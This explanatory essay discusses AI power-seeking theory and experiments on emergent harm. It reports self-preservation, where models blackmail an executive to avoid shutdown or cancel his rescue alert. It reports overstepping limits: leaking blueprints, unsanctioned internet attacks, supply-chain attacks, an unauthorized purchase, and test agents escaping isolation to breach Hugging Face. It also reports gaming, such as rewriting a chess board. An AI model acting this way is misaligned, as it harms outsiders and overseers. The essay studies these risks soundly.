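The coffee machine example has only one goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* whether most goals create the same incentive. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. In this model, the world is a finite set of states, each with a reward, and each action leads from one state to another. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that obtain the most reward.

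Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it pick any of three others, A, B or C. It remains forever in whichever state it reaches, and only the long-run average reward matters.

If the rewards of the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest. Three of the four can be reached only by staying on, so the best outcome requires staying on with a probability of 75 per cent. If *n* final states require staying on and one does not, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 per cent when *n* is 99.

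The theorem doesn't require independent rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 5, 6 and 10, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these assignments, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. To prove the general result, Turner and colleagues swap rewards between states. Whenever shutdown is best, exchanging its reward with A's makes A best, so every assignment that favours shutdown is paired with a different one that favours staying on. In general, this guarantees that staying on is best in at least as many assignments as shutdown is, but the margin can be much narrower than three to one.

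The paper also gives power a precise meaning, the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V\* is the highest total reward the agent can obtain starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can't influence. E is the average over possible reward functions. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

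When each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent must accept whatever reward that state carries. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such draws. A robot that can reach two rooms has more power in this sense than a robot confined to one, even if nobody else is involved.

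Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen, but a living player can reach thousands of other lasting situations. For most ways of assigning rewards to those situations, the best policy avoids immediate death, although very few of the assignments resemble the game's actual scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents with optimal policies would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

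The authors acknowledge that their theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds, while real systems see only part of their surroundings and seldom act optimally. They also don't yet have a formal account of when an agent that seeks power would disempower others. They concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

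### Goals don't come out of a hat

Critics focus most on that concession. A developer who wants a machine to accept shutdown will train it to do so. The other 18 assignments in the example don't matter much if training reliably produces one of the 6 that favour shutdown.

Thorstad illustrates the point with a moral choice. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of swaps that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. His upbringing and capacity for moral learning shaped his values, and he expects reasonably good training to shape an AI's values too.

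Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how the states are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. The same reasoning then implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. In the small example, suppose shutdown offers nine final states that differ only in the colour of the machine's standby light, while staying on still offers three. If all twelve rewards are independent, shutdown now has the best outcome nine times in twelve, or three in four.

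Having nine possible colours of standby light shouldn't make a machine welcome shutdown. If nearly identical states have nearly identical rewards, the nine should count more like one, and the original answer returns. But then the probability depends on which states the machine treats as alike, which is a fact about its values that can't be found just by counting states.

A defender of Turner and colleagues could reply that random goals stand for our ignorance of what training will produce. Tarsney uses them this way, to ask what we could predict about a rational agent if we had no idea what it valued. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have nearly random goals. Gallow chose random desires partly to be charitable to Bostrom, who holds that an intelligent agent could have any final goal. Gallow has invited critics of that choice to say which other distribution would make power-seeking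 likely. The challenge is fair, but answering it would require evidence about how training affects goals.

### From staying on to taking over

A machine could value staying on without doing anything drastic to ensure it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that because certain things would help agents with many different goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference. He says being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and accumulate resources, since that would delay the milk.

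Gallow finds that even agents with random desires do not generally tend to choose survival, self-improvement or resources. He finds that they do tend to leave less to chance and to prefer choices that allow more choices later. In the example of the four final states, an agent keeps more choices open by staying on. But in other decisions, an agent may have more choices later without having more resources or living longer.

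Thorstad adds a further step, from pursuing power to pursuing enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. People also care about others, fairness and the law. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe therefore has to show that the AI's other values would be too weak to hold it back.

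Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues don't show that dangerous aims can arise without being built in. Their theorem would help to explain why people couldn't easily switch off a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the machine would try to do so. An agent whose goal was to save the whales would also have more power, in their sense, if it stayed on.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He proves that if one position offers every prospect that another offers and some extra ones, a rational agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Real choices seldom take that form, because each option usually rules out something that another allows. It can then be impossible to say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants.

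Which of two kinds of influence gives an agent more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out any one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should rule it out, because raising the probability of another would still leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise its probability to 1/2, because ruling out another would raise it only to 1/3.

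Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power. Someone who could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would rarely be better off with less power, whatever their goals. If future AI systems have a good chance of gaining that much power, most goals would make them tempted to seek it, unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt had too many drawbacks. If they live among many rivals of similar strength, as even the most powerful people do today, convergence is little help in predicting what they will do. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any other member's choice of pizza toppings, each of them has absolute power over that choice.

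These objections are strong against predictions of world domination, but harm through a critical system requires much less. A hospital could lose power because a grid agent blocks a shutdown command for twenty minutes during a fault to keep working towards its savings target. If people have already given the agent control of the grid, it doesn't need to seize anything, and the gap between preferring to stay on and killing someone is much narrower than the gap Thorstad describes.

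### Where the disagreement lies

The sceptics' case depends on the premise that competent designers won't produce a dangerous aim by accident. Most of their case holds without the premise about consciousness. They can also accept that machines acquire instrumental goals, as LeCun partly did when he called such goals much weaker drives than built-in objectives. Those who fear emergent aims can easily show that staying switched on is useful to a system. They also have to show that a trained system will pursue that advantage, or a similar one, even when doing so seriously harms people.

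Both premises concern how much weight a trained system gives to people's safety when harming them would help with its task. Thorstad argues that language models give grounds for optimism. Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments on them. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up the research. It refused, saying that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

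That answer shows that the model could recognize what was wrong with the plan when asked directly. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do in the middle of a long task, with tools and a target to meet. Claude warned the Mexican attacker about malicious intent and later carried out much of the attack. The case shows that a system can identify harm and then help cause it, though it isn't an example of an emergent aim, because people had worked to overcome Claude's restrictions. Experiments that put a model's task in conflict with someone's safety are more informative than interviews.

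The two sides also differ over how much risk is acceptable. Bengio, who moderated much of the 2019 debate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to take that risk with humanity's existence. If the remaining 0.1 per cent meant the death of all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives. So someone could agree with LeCun that a dangerous aim is very unlikely to arise by accident and still agree with Russell that designers shouldn't rely on their own competence to prevent it.

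## Experiments on harmful behaviour that nobody asked for

Researchers who test whether a model will harm someone to complete a task have to write the task themselves, and their wording can cause much of the behaviour they observe. If they tell a model to let nothing stop it and it disables its own off switch, it has mostly shown that it follows orders. It would be more worrying if the model did the same while sorting email, without that instruction. The table ranks experiments by how strongly the instructions encourage harm.

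| Pressure in the instructions | Example | What the behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|
| **An order to do it** | Researchers tell a model to answer questions on dangerous subjects wrongly, and it does. | The model can do it and obeys. |
| **A goal, and nothing else matters** | A model with orders to improve public transport at all costs disables the mechanism that oversees it. | The model takes an extreme order literally. |
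| **A goal that conflicts with the operator's** | An email agent whose goal is to serve American interests blackmails an executive who is taking the company global. | The model puts its assigned goal above the people it works for. |
| **An ordinary task with an obstacle** | A model playing chess against a much stronger program rewrites the position on the board. | The model breaks rules when it can't succeed within them. |
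| **No relevant pressure** | An email agent with no special goal and nothing to fear leaks its company's documents. | The model does harm without any prompting. |

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) discuss the chess game and the examples in the top two rows. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They distinguish a system's capability, meaning whether it can do something, from its propensity, meaning how readily it does so. An experiment in which researchers order the harm measures capability and obedience. This helps in assessing the risk from malicious users, who will give such orders, but it provides no evidence about danger that emerges without orders.

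Experiments that tell a model nothing else matters reveal almost as little, because the order rules out every consideration that might have held the model back. In a goal conflict, the model chooses harmful means to a goal that people gave it. These are the first cases in the table that provide evidence about emergent danger. The evidence gets stronger further down the table, as the wording explains less of the outcome.

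### Blackmail at a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, released in June 2025, is the best-known experiment with a goal conflict. It tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut Alex down that afternoon and replace it with another model, and that he was having an affair.

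The researchers varied two conditions. To create a goal conflict, they told Alex that its primary goal was to serve American interests, while the emails showed the company adopting a global outlook. To create a threat, they included emails announcing Alex's replacement. Each run included both conditions, one or neither. In runs with only the threat, Alex had no assigned goal, and the emails described the new model as a better performer with the same priorities.

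In a second scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor, and a firm that claimed to share Alex's goals asked for confidential blueprints. One version included a goal conflict but guaranteed that Alex would stay in operation, so a leak couldn't be an attempt by Alex to save itself.

Nobody told Alex to blackmail anyone or leak anything, but the researchers made the harmful act look like Alex's only way to protect its goal. In the blackmail scenario, colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the rest of the board was out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They then ran each of the 16 models 100 times per condition. For eight of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs with a harmful action.

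| Model | Blackmail, conflict and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, conflict only | Leaving Johnson to die, conflict and threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 | 54 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 | 94 |
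| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 | not in the comparison |

The last column comes from a version that Anthropic describes as extremely contrived. Johnson is stuck in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him, and an automatic alert is on its way to the emergency services. Alex can cancel alerts, but its instructions allow this only for drills and false alarms. Seven of the ten models in the comparison cancelled the alert in more than half their runs. The researchers left out six other models because they cancelled more than 1 per cent of alerts even when the scenario gave them no reason to let Johnson die, which suggested that they had misunderstood it.

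The blackmail figures do not include some other misbehaviour. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Johnson's wife about the affair, posing as an automatic company alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the entire staff about it.

When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone. The only leak came from Llama 4 Maverick, once in a hundred runs. So finding compromising email was not enough to make the models blackmail Johnson.

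Comparing the conditions also helps to explain the behaviour. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson in 80 per cent of runs when it had a goal to protect but never when it faced only replacement, which fits a model pursuing an assigned goal too literally. Claude Opus 4, however, blackmailed him in 86 per cent of runs even when it had no assigned goal and its successor shared its priorities. Some models in that condition reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for the company. Others distrusted the email about the successor, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Staying in operation is a standard example of an instrumental goal, but Anthropic couldn't establish how much of the behaviour came from a drive to survive and how much from poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

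Explicit prohibitions reduced the harmful behaviour but did not stop it. When Claude Opus 4 faced both the conflict and the threat, rules against endangering people, exploiting personal affairs and disclosing secrets cut its blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent of runs and its leaks from 96 to 75 per cent.

### Chimpanzees, actors and desserts

Summerfield and colleagues compare experiments like these with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to Africa as an interpreter. But when he recorded and counted every exchange, he found that the trainers had been cueing Nim's signs without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues suspect some AI researchers are making the same mistake.

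They point out that GPT-4 had human help in the famous story in which it supposedly set out to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. They find the chess result more convincing. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, and they accept that as cheating. But the chess researchers also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, and those might just have been bad chess.

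They object that the blackmail scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so it shows that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. They also want different controls, because many experiments give a model contradictory instructions, such as to finish a job and to shut down, and treat any wavering as resistance to shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver just as much on learning that another was better, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

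Anthropic's study includes control runs without a conflict or a threat, which identify what set off the blackmail. It doesn't test whether the same models would take equally drastic steps in a dilemma with no menace in it.

Anthropic concedes part of the criticism. Its researchers made the models choose between failure and harm so that misbehaviour would take a single form that they could count and compare across models. They acknowledge that putting so many relevant facts together may have led the models to use the affair simply because it was there. They did not expect such behaviour to be common, and when they released the study they knew of no case in real use. They wanted to find possible failures before companies gave agents more autonomy.

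A model might also blackmail a fictional executive because it recognizes the fiction. To test this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or in real use. Over 500 runs, it called the situation a test in 64.8 per cent and real in 21.4 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Johnson in 6.5 per cent of the runs it called a test and 55.1 per cent of those it called real. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only acting out a story. It isn't conclusive, because the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely. The model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

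A commentary in Lawfare takes that reasoning as strong evidence of intent. It argues that the transcripts leave little doubt that the models acted with a guilty mind in the legal sense, though it doesn't claim that they have "true" intentions. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster is a poor guide to how he behaves offstage. If they are right, the rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often agents will do harm in ordinary work. A single case could still do harm, because a model playing a blackmailer can send real threats if it has access to a real email account.

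### Ordinary requests that go wrong

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, used no threats or rival goals. It tested computer-use agents, which operate a computer's programs much as a person would, on variations of everyday tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark. In one case, the user wanted a restricted account on a computer, and the agent weakened the login rules for the whole machine.

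Jones and colleagues count a behaviour as unintended only if it is unsafe, departs from what the user wanted, and follows from harmless instructions in a harmless setting. They exclude simple slips, such as an agent clicking "Delete" when it means to save a file. More capable models will probably stop making such errors. The agent that weakened the login rules, by contrast, did so deliberately, because it had misread the request.

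The researchers built a system that searches for such cases automatically. A language model studies a task, proposes a harm that could plausibly occur, and rewords the request slightly to make that harm more likely, for instance by leaving out a constraint. The agent attempts the task, and the system examines what it did and rewords the request again, checking that the request remains harmless and realistic. From a pool of 361 reworded requests, the search drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5 per cent of those involving the operating system and 60.8 per cent of those involving several applications. Successful wordings often worked on other advanced agents too.

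These percentages measure how often a search with repeated attempts eventually produces harm, starting from requests that a language model had already reworded to make harm more likely. They are not the odds that a single user's request will end in harm. If each rewording had an independent one-in-ten chance of producing harm, a search of twelve attempts would succeed about 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^12). Still, none of the requests was malicious, and among millions of users some will hit on a dangerous wording by chance.

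### Two results from the UK institute

A year after its researchers criticized contrived scenarios, AISI encountered unrequested behaviour that reached real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. In ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total by the investigators' count. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

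Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21 per cent), 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent) and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. However, the runs weren't independent. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and it left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

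AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, so that agents could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full capability. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That fault can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents that had the instructions they needed did the same.

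This was an ordinary task with an obstacle, although the task was to break into something. AISI granted the internet access, but nobody asked for attacks on outsiders. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. That is closer to negligence than to recklessness, so the danger was emergent.

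The institute then tested for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, where the agent could not reach real people. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate every person and system that the agent dealt with. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts at a hard security challenge, all of which had failed. The internet appeared to be available by accident, and the instructions didn't include it among the permitted targets. The researchers measured how often the agent tried a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target depends on, even though nothing in the prompts suggested one.

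GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's filters were again off, and Souly and colleagues think they would have blocked much of this. However, some runs ended while the agent was still stuck on an earlier step, so longer runs might have produced higher rates, and part of the gap between the models could be due to differences in skill. GPT-5.5 also faced fewer scenarios.

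The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often provoked GPT-6 Astra in early testing. The model acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs (52 per cent). After they added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 (8 per cent). The drop suggests that the model had often exploited vague rules, although vagueness doesn't account for the remaining four runs.

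In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply it could receive was an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. Astra took this as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after observing that the message was probably automatic. An agent that asks first should be easier to supervise, provided that a person answers.

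This experiment meets some of the demands in the critique by Summerfield and colleagues, since it counts behaviour across many runs, compares models, and changes one sentence at a time. Its artificial environment is still a problem. GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about whether its environment was real, and Souly and colleagues believe that signs of a simulation may have driven some of the attacks. If so, the test would exaggerate the danger, whereas Claude Opus 4's behaviour in the blackmail scenario suggested that tests might understate it.

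OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may keep to its limits in office work but ignore them when it is stuck on a hacking challenge. A propensity therefore means little without a description of the situation in which it was measured.

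### Emergent misalignment

Training can make a model behave harmfully even when nothing in the prompt pressures it to. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which users were given insecure code without asking for it or being warned about it. When the researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

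The model seems to have become hostile because its training examples showed an assistant quietly harming the people it was helping. The insecure code alone doesn't explain the change, because a model trained on examples in which users requested insecure code for a computer security class did not become hostile.

This is a mixed case. The researchers trained a narrow flaw into the model on purpose, but they didn't plan the broad hostility that came with it, so that part of the danger was emergent. If a company that knew of the finding trained a model the same way and connected it to a power grid without checking for hostility, the danger would be engineered. The same behaviour can therefore go from emergent to engineered as people learn what causes it.

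### From a test rate to a real system

The expected number of harmful events in real use is roughly *N* × *q* × *r*, where *N* is the number of tasks agents carry out, *q* is the share of tasks that present a situation like the one in the test, and *r* is the rate of harm in that situation. Suppose agents carry out ten million tasks a day and *r* is 80 per cent. If one task in a million resembles Alex's dilemma, there will be eight cases of blackmail a day. If one in ten billion does, there will be one about every three and a half years. These experiments estimate *r* but do not measure *q*, so a high rate in the laboratory is compatible with either outcome.

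It is just as hard to extrapolate from a test that finds no harmful behaviour. An agent that leaks secrets once in a thousand runs has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of getting through 100 test runs without a leak. Over ten million tasks, it would leak about 10,000 times. The runs in which no model blackmailed anyone show how much the conflict and the threat mattered, but they are too few to show that agents without those pressures are safe.

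The damage a model can do also depends on its capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI told models to break into a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no security staff to respond, and the test measured only capability because the models were told to attack. Still, a model that attacks without permission in 1 per cent of cases is more dangerous than one that does so in 6 per cent if only the first model's attacks succeed.

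AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, which is somewhat reassuring about products in public use. However, Hugging Face and the people AISI's agents tried to deceive were not part of any test.

Changing a model's instructions can alter the rate of harmful behaviour as much as changing the model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight goals in the blueprint scenario. Each goal conflicted with the company's plans, and the model faced no threat of replacement. It leaked the blueprints in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A water utility therefore can't use published figures for a model to determine how likely its own pump agent is to behave harmfully, even if the agent runs on that model. It would have to test the agent with its own instructions, tools and cost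 target, including on simulated days when no safe level of treatment meets the target.

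## How AI systems come to have access to critical systems

Even after careful testing, a utility has to decide what to connect its pump agent to. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, focuses on this decision. Stix and colleagues would ideally judge a system by its capabilities and propensities, but researchers don't agree on which of these could put an AI beyond human control, or at what level. People who deploy a system can limit its connections before researchers resolve that disagreement.

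Stix and colleagues break access into three parts. The deployment context is the job a system does and where it does it. At a power company, an agent that transcribes old maintenance records has a different deployment context from one that balances the load on the network, even if both run on the same model. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an email account, an internet connection or the means to run code. Permissions are its authorizations to use them. An agent may be able to read a social media site without having permission to post. An agent that has permission to post but no connection to the site can't post until someone supplies the connection.

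Limits on what an agent is permitted to do restrain it only if something enforces them. Stix and colleagues describe an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. They also describe how Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, bought a product when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before buying anything. Both agents had the access they needed to take these actions, and only an instruction or a trained habit was meant to prevent them. If the shop had sent a confirmation code to the user's phone, Operator couldn't have completed the purchase alone.

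Stix and colleagues call a deployment context "high-stakes" if a malfunction there would do severe damage and would be likely to set off other failures, because the surrounding systems are very complex and leave little time to respond. Their leading example is critical infrastructure. They claim that an agent's malfunction would have worse consequences in a control room than in an office, not that it would be more likely there.

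Their main advice is to give a system the fewest affordances and permissions that its task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. To find savings, the water utility's agent needs to read the sensors and the electricity tariff. It doesn't need to control the chemical dosing, because it could send its proposals to an engineer. But if the savings come from adjusting the pumps every few minutes, an engineer who must approve each change will soon become a bottleneck, and the utility will be tempted to let the agent act without approval.

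Stix and colleagues expect the temptation to loosen restrictions on AI systems to grow as the systems improve, because restricting a more capable system means giving up more value. They also warn that future systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant them extra access. They think that if these pressures go unmanaged, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a disaster as soon as something goes wrong. They don't give a probability or date.

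### Granted, misconfigured, inherited and taken

An agent can come to control a town's pumps in four ways.

| How the access arises | Example | What the utility could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Granted on purpose** | Managers connect the agent to the pumps so that it can run them overnight. | Narrow the agent's permissions, or leave it unconnected. |
| **Misconfigured** | A technician means to let the agent read the pump settings but also lets it change them. | Check the actual settings against the intended ones. |
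| **Inherited** | The agent can't reach the pumps, but it can send jobs to a maintenance program that can. | Trace what every connected program can reach. |
| **Taken** | The agent breaks into the pump controls. | Strengthen security and watch for intrusions. |

Misconfigured or inherited access can be either granted or taken, depending on what the agent is authorized to do rather than what it is technically able to do. If a technician's mistake leaves the pump settings open and the agent changes them in the ordinary course of its work, the utility has accidentally granted the access. If the agent's instructions tell it to leave the settings alone, it takes the access by changing them, just as someone who walks through an unlocked door marked "No entry" is trespassing. Similarly, the utility authorized the maintenance program to operate the pumps, but that authority doesn't extend to every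 agent that can send the program a job.

People usually give AI systems access on purpose, because the systems need it for ordinary tasks. For example, an agent needs to install software to do much programming and send email to arrange a meeting. AISI gave agents internet access so they could download tools, and those agents later acted against outsiders. The people who grant access need not intend any harm, and often nobody thinks of it as a decision about danger.

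### What 177,000 tools allow agents to do

In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, measured what kinds of access people are giving to agents. Stein collected public tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one that searches a database and another that edits it.

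Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, entries that no user had starred, and everything that wasn't a working server with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers. These offered 177,436 tools, created from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a drone's course. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time.

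| Type of tool | Share of published tools (%) | Share of downloads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6 | 31.7 |
| Reasoning | 13.4 | 3.3 |
| Action | 36.0 | 64.8 |

About a third of published tools can take actions, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27 per cent at the start of the period to 65 per cent at the end. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

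Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and those records count installations and omit tools that run on someone else's machine. The calculation also treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine action tools and one perception tool, somebody who installs it just to read data adds nine to the action count. The figures are good evidence that people increasingly install software that lets agents act, but they don't measure how often agents act.

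To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools supported occupations in the middle of the scale, such as computer systems administration. Relatively few supported high-stakes occupations, with finance the main exception. High-stakes tools included ones for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handled the less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, processed images but didn't authorize prescriptions.

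The number of servers that can make payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over roughly the same period, from 4,888 to 177,000, so payment servers seem to have grown at about the same rate as everything else. Tools for industry, public safety, health care, logistics and a few similar fields made up 5 per cent of the collection, and their servers accounted for about 1 per cent of downloads.

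These small shares are only partly reassuring about critical systems. A water company has no reason to publish the software that connects an agent to its pumps, so the most worrying connections are the least likely to appear in a public collection. Stein therefore describes the findings as a lower bound. The occupational scale can also mislead, because systems administration ranks as medium-stakes on average, but the administrator of a grid operator's network can do far more damage than the administrator of a bookshop's. A tool that moves a mouse and clicks isn't tied to any field, and it lets an agent open a circuit breaker if the computer it runs on can do so. General-purpose tools of this kind rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads.

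Many organizations supervise their agents closely. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents in which 68 per cent typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. But people may soon make fewer of the decisions about access. Among newly published servers, the share showing signs of help from an AI programming agent rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026, though people still published those servers. If agents come to write the tools they need in the middle of a task, there may be no point at which a person decides whether to grant access.

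### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case of an AI system exceeding its access began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text called a flag. The instructions made clear that agents should use only the flaw they were given, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

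OpenAI ran AI agents on isolated virtual computers without internet access and intended them to work separately. It allowed the agents to connect only to an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. They misused this service to leave one another messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

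Many of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues explain that an agent with an impossible task searches widely for ways to cheat. Once it found the message board, it could join hundreds of other agents doing the same.

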